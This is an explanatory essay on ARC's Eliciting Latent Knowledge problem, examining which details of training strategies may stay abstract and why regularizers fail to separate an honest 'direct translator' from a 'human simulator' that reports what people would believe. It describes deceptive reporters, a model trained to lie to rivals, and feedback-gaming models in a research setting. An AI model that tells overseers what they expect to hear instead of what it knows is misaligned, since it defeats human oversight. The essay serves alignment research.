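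Christiano and colleagues go further in the appendix set in the Game of Life, where they write both reporters as code. The world there is a grid of cells that are alive or dead. People can't see the cells. They see only total counts over large blocks, from which they infer objects such as a five-cell shape that moves diagonally. The predictor assigns probabilities to entire histories of the grid. The direct translator converts an object's name into a pattern of cells and adds up the probability of every history that has the pattern in the right place. The human simulator takes the counts from each history, runs the human's inference on them and reports the result. (This code has a slip too: the human's inference starts from the predictor's prior beliefs, even though the appendix has just defined separate ones for people.)

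Some readers without much technical training preferred this level of detail. Holden Karnofsky, an ARC board member with almost no formal technical education, described his attempt at the problem in a January 2022 comment under *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. He had read only some of the appendices but sometimes found the ones with pseudocode and the Game of Life clearer than the Bayes net diagrams.

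### What the code settles

In the prose description, the reporter reads "the predictor's internal state", but in the code it reads only z, not the video, the actions or the predictor's parameters. To use the human simulator as a counterexample to the code, the breaker therefore has to assume that z records the video and the actions, or at least as much of them as a person would need to answer.

The reporter also can't directly use what the predictor has learned about how people think, because the reporter has its own parameters, θ_reporter. Christiano and colleagues say such sharing seems almost inevitable if the two are trained together. They still prefer to analyze a reporter that models people by itself, since that counterexample is simpler and applies more widely. The code doesn't specify whether training the reporter also changes θ.

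The reporter also gets a single value of z, whereas in the main text it works from a probability distribution over all the variables. It therefore answers about one definite world and never has to state a probability, which makes its answers easier to judge. If the diamond stays in the room, for example, it is hard to say whether "10% likely to stay" was an unambiguously worse answer than "90%". To estimate a probability, we can draw many values of z and count the reporter's answers. If it answers that the diamond is gone for 20 draws out of 1,000, the estimate is 2%.

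During training, z comes from `posterior`, which is conditioned on the outcome. When the planner is choosing between actions, there is no outcome yet, so z would have to come from `prediction`. The appendix doesn't include code for this stage, but the switch is reasonable because the KL term pulls the two distributions together. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) also says that sampling from the prior works after training in these models, even though training uses samples from the posterior.

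The reporter's only input is z, which might not contain information about tampering beyond what the video shows. In the usual version of this kind of model, as in *Bottleneck Conditional Density Estimation* (2016), the function that generates the outcome also takes the conditions that led to it as input. ARC's `observation` receives only z, so everything about an action that affects the video has to pass through z. But z could just be a copy of the video. All the reasoning about thieves and fakes would then happen inside `prediction`, which would output only probabilities for different videos.

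The predictor's loss is the same in these cases. In the example with the thief, `prediction` would give the exact footage a probability of 0.4, `posterior` would put all its probability on that footage, and `observation` would reproduce it perfectly. The KL divergence would be 0.916 and the other term would be 0, so the total would be the same as before.

In that world, no reporter that reads only z can distinguish a diamond from a flawless fake, because the two videos are identical. The predictor has still computed that a swap occurred, so the breaker wins. The builder can reply by letting the reporter also read the intermediate calculations inside `prediction`, which fits the original description of reading the predictor's internal state. That makes the direct translator possible again, but the human simulator still matches the direct translator's loss on every training scene.

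## Which parts of a proposal may stay abstract?

ARC's pseudocode leaves most of its functions as comments, and the arguments in prose leave out far more, including how long training runs, how the people who label scenes avoid mistakes, and what it means in general for a network to know something. Some of these gaps help the builder and others help the breaker, so whether an omission is fair depends partly on who gains from it.

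### Training that finds the lowest loss

The breaker usually predicts what training would produce by assuming an idealized learner that finds the model with the lowest total loss. Gradient descent on real neural networks may stop well short of that model. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the breaker's standard move as a counterexample where "you get what you train for". If the builder proposes training on a loss L, the breaker looks for a world where the model chooses its outputs to make L small, by whatever means work.

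Suppose the builder has a panel of experts cross-examine the reporter, and gives the reporter a low loss whenever they find its answers convincing. The breaker describes a reporter that predicts which answers the panel will find convincing and gives those. Its loss is at least as low as an honest reporter's, because the panel will sometimes find a true answer unconvincing.

The idealized learner, which finds the model with the lowest total loss, can help either side. It helps the breaker if that model is the human simulator, and it helps the builder if an added penalty gives the direct translator the lowest loss. In either case, real training might find a different model.

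*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two replies for a builder who objects to the breaker's move. The builder can argue that a real model wouldn't learn to game the loss L, perhaps because regularization disfavors it. This reply depends on how training works, so the builder has to describe the part of training that prevents the gaming. The builder can instead argue that the strategy works even if the model is deliberately minimizing L. In that case the builder accepts the idealized learner and can leave the optimizer vague.

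### Failures that don't count

ARC doesn't let the breaker choose just any reporter with a perfect loss. For example, the breaker can't choose one that answers "banana" in 2022, even if no training scene dates from that year. Christiano and colleagues admit that any hope of generalization requires either regularization or some hypothesis about which networks gradient descent tends to find, but they "brush this issue under the rug" until they discuss regularizers directly.

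This exclusion favors the builder. Without it, the breaker could defeat every strategy with the same trick, and nobody would learn anything about latent knowledge. The concession is reasonable because the banana reporter is a working reporter with an arbitrary exception added. Almost any realistic method of favoring simpler models would remove the exception, including common ones such as stopping training early.

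The human simulator follows one rule for every scene, with no such exception. Regularization strong enough to rule out "banana" may therefore not rule out the human simulator, and the breaker can still use it.

### Labels without mistakes

ARC also assumes that people never mislabel a training scene. This favors the builder too, because the human simulator would match mistaken labels better than the direct translator would. Some researchers see such mistakes as the central problem. Christiano and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that, for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best way to predict the labels will always involve modelling the person who gives them.

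They set the issue aside partly because a strategy that prefers the direct translator when the labels are perfect should tolerate a few errors. They don't give a formula, but one follows from the penalized loss L + λP if a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0. Let ε be the share of scenes with wrong labels. The human simulator matches every label and has L = 0, while the direct translator has L = ε. Training prefers the direct translator when

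ε < λ[P(simulator) − P(translator)].

Suppose the penalties, already multiplied by λ, are 0.003 for the simulator and 0.001 for the translator. The strategy then works with one wrong label in 1,000 but not with three. If the translator has the larger penalty, the right-hand side is negative and the strategy fails even with perfect labels. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to find a suitable penalty first and then see how large a margin it leaves.

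Christiano and colleagues have several ideas for keeping labelling errors rare enough. An AI critic could point out how a confident labeller might be wrong, and people could decline to label anything they then felt unsure about. Researchers could also relabel or discard the few scenes that most influence the reporter. If training needed a billion labels without a single error, the error rate would have to be around one in a billion, which Christiano and colleagues think might be achievable with enough paranoia. If the reporter needed only 10,000 examples, any error rate well below one in 10,000 would be acceptable.

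But the error rate may not be the right thing to measure. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study students that learn from flawed supervisors. They prove, for squared loss and linear models, that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors remain after passing through the student's learning process. An invented example shows why. The inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, each correct label equals its input, and the student fits a straight line through the origin.

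| Supervisor | Errors in the four labels | Sum of squared errors | Slope the student learns (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 4 | 1.45 |

The two supervisors are equally inaccurate, but A's errors cancel out, while the student learns all of B's. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a neural reporter, which isn't a linear model, but it supports ARC's remark that *systematic* errors are the ones to worry about, since a model can learn their pattern.

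People don't always notice such errors either. In an experiment from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators guessed which of two blog posts had a male author. Their labels were perfectly consistent, so a check for contradictions would have found nothing wrong, but only 60% were right on the test examples and 53.8% on the training examples.

### Reasoning as a Bayes net

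The Bayes net helps both players because it lets them state what each reporter does. It probably helps the builder more. Christiano and colleagues doubt that an honest reporter would be easier to train with a messier predictor, and suspect that training one would be harder.

A builder can't rebut a counterexample by pointing out that real networks are messier than a Bayes net, because ARC requires the strategy to handle a Bayes net too, "regardless of how likely that is". ARC also considered other kinds of predictor, including one that makes deductions in propositional logic, and found similar counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues allow that messiness could change when a strategy fails. As a caricature, they imagine a method that fails once a Bayes net passes a billion parameters but works up to a trillion in a realistic network.

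A strategy that handled every Bayes net would still be incomplete. The predictor might train a smaller model inside itself, for instance to simulate some objects quickly, and the reporter would then have to extract the inner model's latent knowledge too. ARC leaves out such cases, which again favors the builder. Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether the Bayes net version made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

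### Three attempts at better labels

ARC was equally lenient with three strategies that use better data to try to distinguish between the reporters. All three collect correct labels for scenes that an ordinary viewer would misjudge.

In the simplest proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. A viewer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies the viewer gets this scene wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

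The breaker replies with a better human simulator, one that checks for every weakness a person could think of. This simulator can't reason perfectly, since a scene might include an encrypted message that can't feasibly be decoded, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to. If the predictor correctly predicted that the tampered footage would look normal, it must have detected the weakness that the operator used, and a good enough simulator could detect it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator would get the scene wrong as well.

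The two reporters are therefore tied again. Later, a stronger AI corrupts the vault's computer memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The improved simulator still reasons only with human concepts, so it reports that all is well. The builder never said who the operator was or how cunning they had to be, but this omission doesn't matter, because a human can understand any human operator's plan.

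AI assistants could help people learn the missing fact about transistors. The breaker accepts that debate and amplification produce honest assistants, but still wins because people run out of computation before they learn everything the predictor knows.

Imitative generalization is supposed to close that gap by searching for the manual that most improves people's predictions. The breaker grants that this search works too, but the best manual may amount to a new Bayes net with no variable for "diamond" or "robber". In one example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI makes long-term predictions using strange principles about memes and societies that don't refer to what any individual believes or wants. People who adopted such a net could predict the footage very well but have no idea how to label anything else. The new net might also keep a variable's name but change its meaning, which could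 be worse because people might not notice.

Christiano and colleagues grant these methods without recommending them. They warn that there may be no viable way to train such assistants, and call imitative generalization even more speculative. Granting the methods makes the counterexamples stronger, because a builder can't answer a counterexample by saying that someone will soon invent a better form of debate.

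### A test for leaving things out

ARC's practice suggests a general rule for which details can stay open, though ARC didn't write one down. A detail can stay open if the strategy fails in the same way however the detail is filled in, as with the operator's cunning. It can also stay open if the breaker settles it in the builder's favor and still wins, as with the honesty of the assistants. It can't stay open if the strategy's success depends on it, as with the stopping time in the earlier example.

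The breaker's generosity is a quick way to cover many versions of a strategy at once. Let d be one way of filling in the detail, and let d* be an ideal version that is at least as good for the builder as any other. Then

if the strategy fails with d*, it fails with every d.

A strategy that fails with perfect labels will also fail with flawed ones. But if a strategy succeeds with perfect labels, the builder still has to show that it would succeed with the labels people can really produce. The builder may therefore have to specify details that could stay abstract while the breaker was winning.

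The argument also requires d* to be the best case for the builder, but the idealized learner isn't. A strategy might work because real training stops before reaching the lowest loss. The breaker can't rule out that strategy by assuming a perfect optimizer, but a builder who relies on it has to describe the imperfect optimizer.

### What does it mean for a model to know?

The missing definition of knowledge is harder to defend than any of these, because the problem is to get a model to report what it knows. ARC again responds that the failures so far have been blatant. If strategies became so good that people argued about whether the AI had really known, Christiano and colleagues would regard that as significant progress. They don't expect a formal definition until somebody has solved the problem.

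The defense works only if the breaker chooses cases where an answer is clearly wrong. Suppose people believe that miasma causes flu, while their AI's predictions involve viruses. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't accept an answer about miasma as a counterexample, because the people's idea of miasma isn't rich enough to make any answer unambiguously wrong. But if someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one, it is plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even though philosophers could argue about what makes it the "same" chair.

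A more serious objection is that a network may contain representations that look like beliefs but aren't its own. A predictor for the SmartVault might track what the thief believes, what a guard believes and what later investigators would conclude. Suppose the thief is right about the diamond's location in every training scene. A reporter that reads off the thief's beliefs then has a perfect loss. Now suppose that after training, a guard locks the real diamond in a safe and leaves a fake on the pedestal, and the thief steals the fake. The reporter will say the diamond is in the thief's pack, because that is what the thief believes.

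This case doesn't weaken ARC's defense. If the predictor correctly foresees the guard opening the safe and finding the diamond, the answer is wrong and the predictor knows it, so the breaker wins without a definition. The defense runs into trouble when the predictor has several parts that disagree. One part might be right in every training scene and wrong later, and there might be several plausible rules for combining the parts into a single opinion. It is then unclear what the predictor as a whole believes, so the breaker can't claim an unambiguous failure.

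The builder can't rely on the undefined word in any of these cases. "Train the reporter to output what the predictor believes" becomes a training strategy only once the builder specifies something measurable that distinguishes the predictor's beliefs from its records of other people's beliefs. By the test above, the breaker can leave "knowledge" undefined because the human simulator fails under any sensible definition, but the builder has to define it if the strategy's success depends on distinguishing knowledge from everything else in the network.

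The missing definition also causes practical trouble. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". People can check a map and label it false, but they don't know how the model would classify it. If a method for reading the model's knowledge returns "true", the method may have failed to elicit what the model knows, or it may have correctly read a model that is wrong about Bissau.

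### Does real training copy the labeller?

Many machine-learning researchers would object that real training, unlike the idealized learner, doesn't just find the lowest loss. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarizes evidence that neural networks fit simpler functions earlier in training. It also cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes. If the truth is simpler for the network than the labeller's pattern of errors, the network might learn the truth even though copying the errors would give a lower loss.

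ARC answers that the breaker needs only one plausible world where this doesn't happen. The same evidence makes such a world easy to imagine. The strong models avoided some but not all of their teachers' errors, and Harris and colleagues expect models to learn a systematic error when a simple bad habit, such as agreeing with the user, lowers the loss a lot. The evidence may well make the human simulator less likely, but to win a round with it, the builder would need an argument that a particular training procedure avoids the human simulator in every plausible world.

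Harris and colleagues also ran a small experiment with flawed feedback, in which a 7-billion-parameter language model judged whether users' answers to one-digit addition problems were correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and approving one earned a reward that varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If those amounts were spread evenly, approving and rejecting wrong answers earned about the same on average, much like the tie between ARC's reporters. After ordinary training, the false-positive rate (how often the model approved wrong answers) was 47.9%, almost the same as before training.

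They then added to each training prompt a description of how suggestible the evaluator was. When the test prompt described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, the false-positive rate fell to an average of 21.6% over nine runs. The runs differed only in their random seeds, but six worked and three kept the old behavior. This is encouraging for practical work, but a builder who must handle the worst case would have to explain the three failures.

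### What probes learn from easy cases

Experiments on easy labels mostly use probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activations. They are much simpler than ARC's reporter but do a similar job. Early work tried to avoid labels altogether. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, built its ELK project on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. CCS presents a statement twice, once with "yes" after it and once with "no". If the probe gives these versions the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, its loss is

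(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two answers are consistent, and the second is small when the probe is confident. The probe has no labeller to copy, but it can still get a low loss without tracking the truth. If the prompt mentions a character who has an opinion on every statement, a probe that tracks those opinions can give probabilities of 1 and 0, as a truthful probe can, and both then have a loss of zero.

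Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, several other methods that use no labels, and probes trained on easy labelled comparisons of numbers. One task was to tell a right solution to a school math problem from a wrong one. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and added a distracting feature to it. When the feature was a character who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the methods follow whichever feature is most prominent to the model.

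Canavan and colleagues' results on politicians' statements fit that explanation. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods followed its political leaning more closely than its truth. None of the methods fine-tunes the whole model, so the results don't cover a reporter trained that way.

Easy labels did better on another of their tasks, spotting malicious computer commands. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen safe case above a randomly chosen malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but 0.67 on one with 8 billion. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found reasonable generalization from limited supervision. Such results make the baseline more believable as a practical method. But ARC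 is worried about questions whose answers researchers don't have, and they can't score a probe on those.

The closest laboratory version of two reporters with the same loss is in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). A language model reads a secret bit in its instructions and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model until it gave a false answer in every rival trial he evaluated, then fitted probes to recover the true bit.

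On ally trials, the truth and the answer that the task calls for are always the same, so the labels don't determine which of the two a probe fitted only on those trials should track. On rival trials they are opposites. There the ally-only probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 at the network's final layer, so it ranked nearly every pair of trials backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the model still represented the true bit and the ally-only probe was tracking something else.

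The rival feature here is the answer the task calls for, which isn't quite the same as a mistaken human's belief. The better probe also had about twice as many examples, including correct labels for deceptive cases. An ELK builder has no such labels for the scenes that matter. Because the bit appears in the prompt, the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it.

The reversal doesn't always happen. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In another test, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

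The choice of layer also mattered. Every model he plotted whose final-layer probe ranked trials backwards had an earlier layer where an ally-only probe reached 1.000. "Fit a probe on the honest cases" is too abstract to be a strategy here, because its success depends on which layer the probe reads. The builder would have to choose that layer without labelled deceptive cases to check it against.

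## Which regularizers could be broken without full details?

Better labels can't separate two reporters that give the same answer on every training scene. A regularizer might, because it can depend on how a reporter works inside as well as on what it answers. Christiano and colleagues tried several. Their pseudocode adds the penalty, weighted by λ = 0.1, to the question-answering loss. The function that computes the penalty starts out as a comment, and each proposal fills it in differently.

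With perfect labels, only the penalty separates the two reporters, so training would prefer the same one if λ were 0.01 or 1.

There is still an upper limit on λ. Suppose a reporter that answers "yes" to everything has a penalty of 0 and a loss of 0.3, while the direct translator has a penalty of 2 and a loss of 0. With λ = 0.1 the translator's total is 0.2, so training prefers it. With λ = 0.2 its total is 0.4, and training prefers the reporter that has learned nothing. The right value depends on the units of the penalty, so 0.1 is only a placeholder. (The line couldn't run as Python anyway, because `lambda` is a reserved word.)

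### Penalizing complexity

A human simulator has to contain the whole human model, including every concept, how they relate, and a procedure for reasoning with them. The direct translator only needs a rule for finding each concept in the predictor. That seems like less to store, so a complexity penalty might favor the translator.

ARC's code for this penalty is one line, which returns the squared norm of the reporter's parameters (the sum of their squares). This is a crude measure, because it can give a lower penalty to a network with more parameters. Suppose part of a network has to multiply a number by 4. A single weight of 4 has a penalty of 16, but two weights of 2, applied one after the other, have a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that the squared norm probably isn't the most realistic choice and would need careful attention to the architecture. Stopping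 training early, or shrinking the weights slightly at every step, might have a similar effect.

They left the choice between these open because they thought the same counterexample would defeat essentially all of them. The translator's complexity can grow with the predictor's Bayes net, which has no obvious size limit, while the simulator's complexity depends only on the human's Bayes net.

As an invented illustration, suppose the simulator takes 10 million parameters however large the predictor is. The translator takes 1 million, plus one for every 1,000 variables in the predictor's net. If the net has N variables, the translator is simpler when

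1,000,000 + N/1,000 < 10,000,000,

which means when N is below 9 billion.

| Variables in the predictor's net | Translator's parameters | Simulator's parameters | Reporter that training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 million | 10 million | translator |
| 9 billion | 10 million | 10 million | neither |
| 10 trillion | about 10 billion | 10 million | simulator |

A different measure of complexity would move the crossing point but not remove it, as long as the translator's penalty grows without limit and the simulator's doesn't. The breaker can therefore answer any such measure by making the predictor bigger, so the builder has no reason to name one.

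The translator is still practical to train in this example. Even in the last row, it has only one parameter for every 1,000 variables in the predictor's net, so training it might add little to the total compute. The regularizer favors the simulator because the simulator is even smaller.

The builder can make the translator's job easier by training separate reporters for narrow kinds of question, or even a single question. Christiano and colleagues suggest that one trusted narrow reporter could be useful, because the builder could then train a general reporter to agree with it. A translator that only has to say whether the diamond is in the room needs rules for just a few concepts, while the simulator still needs the whole human model. Suppose this cuts the translator to 10,000 parameters plus one for every 100,000 variables. The crossing point moves from 9 billion variables to about 1 trillion,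 but a predictor with 10 trillion variables is still past it.

ARC gives an example of how translation could get more complicated as the predictor grows. A person asks how many people are in a room, and the predictor models the room using low-level physics. Translation is fairly simple if the predictor models rigid bodies, but gets progressively more complicated if it models molecules, atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues concede that this isn't very realistic and couldn't continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They think other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect, and they point out that the inner workings of existing neural networks already look complicated enough to make translation hard.

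To defend the penalty, a builder would have to challenge this step. It would be enough to show that the translator stays less complex than the simulator in every plausible world, whichever complexity measure the builder used. Without such an argument, the penalty can make the outcome worse than in the baseline, where it was unclear which reporter training would find. With the penalty, an idealized learner reliably finds the simulator past the crossing point.

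Christiano and colleagues would still use such penalties if they had to deploy a powerful AI with little preparation. They would train many reporters under different combinations of penalties and distrust an action if *any* reporter reported tampering. A penalty that happened to favor the simulator would then spoil only some reporters. They warn that this stops working if the training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

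### Penalizing computation time

The builder can also penalize or cap the time a reporter takes to answer. The simulator has to run human reasoning over the whole human Bayes net to answer even one question, while the translator might only look up something the predictor has already worked out.

ARC's code reads a clock before and after running the reporter and returns the difference. Taken literally, this wouldn't train anything, because an ordinary network does the same amount of arithmetic whatever its parameters are, and gradient descent can't differentiate through a clock reading. Christiano and colleagues note that the parameters would have to control how long the reporter runs, and that in practice one would calculate the time from the architecture and the input. They didn't design such an architecture because they saw a more basic problem with the approach.

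As before, the problem starts with a bigger predictor. If its net has 10 trillion variables, answering almost any question may require looking at many of them, which takes a long time even if each look is quick. This would be a complete counterexample if the simulator always took the same amount of time.

However, the simulator that ARC's attempts at better labels failed to rule out does the best inference it can, and better inference takes longer. The translator can reuse the results of the predictor's inference instead of starting from scratch. A bigger predictor has done more of this work, so the translator's advantage might grow along with the computation it needs.

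A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked why reuse wouldn't help with the complexity penalty too. It does help, because the translator doesn't have to store the predictor's model, but the parameter counts above already account for this. However, a harder scene can increase the simulator's running time without increasing its complexity, because an instruction to "do the best inference you can" takes the same number of parameters however long it runs.

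The breaker must therefore also assume that human inference is fairly easy on the training questions. In the invented example, where the predictor has 10 trillion variables, this assumption determines whether the simulator is faster than the translator. If the translator does one operation for each of its 10 billion parameters and human reasoning about a scene takes 1 billion operations, the simulator is ten times faster. But making sense of the scene might require trying every combination of 40 yes-or-no facts. There are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, so the translator would then be about 100 times faster, even if the simulator could check each combination in one operation.

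Scenes that stump both reporters, such as one with an encrypted message, don't help the builder. A useful training question must be one that people can label confidently and the predictor has already answered, but that the simulator could answer only after a long search. It isn't obvious that there are enough such questions.

Even with a good supply of them, translation has to be the most cost-effective way of saving time. If only speed mattered, the fastest reporter might be a table of memorized training answers, which would be useless on new scenes. The builder can discourage that by penalizing complexity as well, but this brings back the translator's weakness. Write T for a reporter's running time and C for its complexity, with weights λ_T and λ_C. The translator beats the simulator when

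λ_T (T_simulator − T_translator) > λ_C (C_translator − C_simulator).

With 40 facts to search through, the difference in time is about 1.1 trillion operations and the difference in complexity is about 10 billion parameters. So the builder has to count each operation as at least about a hundredth of a parameter. On the easy scenes, the left-hand side is negative, so no choice of weights works.

A builder who thinks the translator would win here has to say which questions make inference hard and how to weigh speed against complexity. The breaker's case is also incomplete, because Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever dataset that would give the translator a large enough advantage. They left that idea for further research and write that this counterexample offers "much more hope" than the ones before it. *Prizes for ELK proposals* asks entrants to assume that a person questioning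 the reporter can't think of questions that require hard inference, but it also allows that the algorithm's designer might find a trick for generating them.

Christiano and colleagues would also accept a lowest-loss reporter that is not fully honest, one that uses direct translation somewhere inside it but sometimes does something else. They think the hardest part is finding any training objective for which direct translation is the answer.

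If the breaker *is* allowed to assume that human simulation is both simpler and faster than translation, the assumption defeats much more than these two penalties. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* from 2022 applies it to proposals that reward a reporter when its answers vary a lot with the predictor's internal state. The human simulator can use that state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds that fit the video. Its answers then vary a lot, and it is still simpler and faster than the translator.

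### A test case in the Game of Life

Nobody has measured how fast a translator grows as its predictor does. To make the argument less dependent on intuition, Christiano and colleagues restate it in the Game of Life, the grid world in which they wrote both reporters as code. The mathematician John Conway devised its rules. Each cell has eight neighbors, and at every step:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbors survives.
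- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The predictor knows these rules, but people don't. They see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and from these totals they have learned to recognize seven kinds of object.

| Object | Live cells | Behavior | Where people think it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | varies | grows and shrinks at random | a collision between two objects |
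| Stable | varies | stays still | Active settles into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | flickers between sizes | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | moves along a row or column at speed 2 | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

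Active and Stable are catch-all categories for patterns that confuse people. The percentages are rules of thumb for a deterministic world. If only one change can happen at a time, an active region turns into something else on 19% of steps, so people would expect 0.81¹⁰, or about 12%, of such regions to still be active after ten steps. The predictor could instead work out what each region will do.

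The predictor starts with a probability for every possible history of the cells, sets it to zero for each history that contradicts the observations, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. People do the same with histories of objects.

Every question asks for the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time. Write P_AI(h) for the predictor's probability for a history h after this elimination. The translator answers

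Σ P_AI(h) × (1 if h has the object's cell pattern there, 0 if it doesn't),

where the sum runs over all histories. The simulator answers

Σ P_AI(h) × P_H(object there | block totals in h),

where P_H is the probability that people would give after seeing those totals.

Suppose three histories start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the totals so far rule out the second. The other two now have probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.29. The likelier history has a D at the place in question, and the other has something else there but produces the same block totals throughout. The translator therefore answers 71%. If people who saw those totals would be 95% sure of a D, the simulator answers 95%.

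Christiano and colleagues compare complexity by assuming that most of the code adds little, except for two functions. The translator needs `convert_pattern`, which stores the cell pattern for each object, and the simulator needs `human_inference`, which stores the human rules for how objects behave. If the objects were larger, the patterns would grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules would grow more slowly. As an invented example, suppose that for objects of k cells the patterns take k units of code and the rules take 100√k. The two are equal at k = 10,000. At a million cells, the translator needs 1 million units and the simulator needs 100,000.

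The same argument applies to running time. The translator must check every cell in a pattern, so its running time grows in proportion to k. Christiano and colleagues assume that people who deal with larger objects also see the world more coarsely. Under that assumption, the time needed to check whether a history of objects fits the totals grows more slowly than k, so for large enough objects the simulator is faster as well as simpler.

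The counterexample depends mostly on these assumptions, and the example as printed doesn't satisfy them. Objects A to E have at most 33 cells between them, so the translator has very little to store. It would probably be the simpler reporter, in which case the complexity penalty would succeed. The counterexample needs a version with much larger objects, which the appendix describes but doesn't construct. Those objects would also need to have no short description. If a million-cell pattern consisted of one small part repeated many times, the translator could store just that part and the instruction to repeat it.

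The catch-all categories favor the breaker, because no single cell pattern corresponds to "Active" and the translator would need a more complicated rule for it. However, `human_inference` goes through every possible history of objects, of which there could be astronomically many. That number needn't increase with k, so the breaker's argument can still hold, but the objects might have to be enormous before the simulator became faster. The appendix therefore assumes that human inference is manageable, as the breaker did for the vault, rather than showing it.

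One of the sample questions doesn't fit the setup either. It asks where a D at (4, 10) on step 30 will be on step 34, and the answer given is (5, 11). Moving by one cell inside a block of a million cells leaves the block's total unchanged, so it is hard to see how people would know the answer.

The code also contains a few plain mistakes. Because `human_inference` starts from the predictor's prior beliefs, the slip mentioned earlier, it would pass histories of cells to a function that expects histories of objects. It would also give the simulated human the predictor's knowledge of how the world works, which is the very thing people lack in this example. The translator's last line tries to add up the entries of a variable that holds a single number, and the simulator uses two different names for the same history. (The prose had a similar slip. A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* noticed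 that a sentence about making sure to learn the direct translator said "human simulator" instead.)

Anyone who has read the surrounding text can correct these lines in a minute or two. Repairing the argument about size would take more work, because someone would have to describe large objects whose patterns are harder to store than the rules for their behavior.

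## Which regularizers had to be written out first?

Most people understand a penalty on complexity or running time well enough to attack it before anyone writes code. Christiano and colleagues also tried penalties whose descriptions leave it unclear what training should measure. They considered penalizing a reporter for relying on what the predictor works out late in its computation, for working with many different predictors, and for giving inconsistent answers across scenes. Writing these penalties out as algorithms exposed problems that were hard to see in the prose descriptions, including some that a breaker could have used to win.

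### Depending on the end of the computation

The predictor computes its variables in some order, and the predicted video comes last because nothing remains to compute after it. A reporter that relies on the video is suspect, because a direct translator should be able to use variables further "upstream", such as the ones that represent the diamond itself.

The builder lets the reporter read any of the predictor's internal values but penalizes it for all the computation that produced the ones it reads. Christiano and colleagues compare this to attaching a question-answering head to every layer of a neural network and preferring the heads on early layers.

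This charge alone has a loophole. A reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which take no computation, and then repeat all of the predictor's work itself. The builder therefore charges for the reporter's own computation too, and the penalty for a question becomes

(computation behind the values the reporter reads) + (the reporter's own computation).

Suppose a thief covers the camera with a screen showing an undisturbed room, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The predictor simulates these events in order, with the theft at, say, second 20 and the rip at second 60. Once the simulation reaches second 20, the translator can answer that the diamond is gone. The human simulator can't answer until second 60, because what people believe depends on the rip, so it has the larger penalty.

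The code combines the two charges into one. The predictor can compute each entry of z from the earlier ones plus a random number. Call the full list of random numbers the noise, ε. Training follows the baseline's code, with three changes:

1. When `posterior` produces z, keep the noise ε that went into it.
2. Give the reporter ε instead of z.
3. Use the time the reporter takes as the penalty.

A reporter that needs a late entry of z has to recompute all the earlier entries that the late one depends on. Reading downstream variables therefore automatically takes more computation, and nobody has to decide which variables count as downstream. The code shows more clearly than the prose that the new penalty is just the running-time penalty with different inputs.

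### A reporter that couldn't see the scene

A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* found a problem with replacing z by the noise. In the code as first published, the reporter received only the question, the noise and its own parameters. The noise is a list of random numbers that the code draws in the same way for every scene, so the reporter could not tell a robbery from a quiet night and could only guess from how often each answer was right.

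One of the report's authors at ARC first replied that the noise isn't independent of the scene, because it is the noise that reproduces the scene when fed into the predictor. A commenter then pointed out that fresh random numbers would have worked just as well in the printed code. The author agreed that there was a mistake. They had been imagining a predictor that generates everything from scratch, but ARC's generates only what happens after an action. The code now also gives the reporter `before` and `action`.

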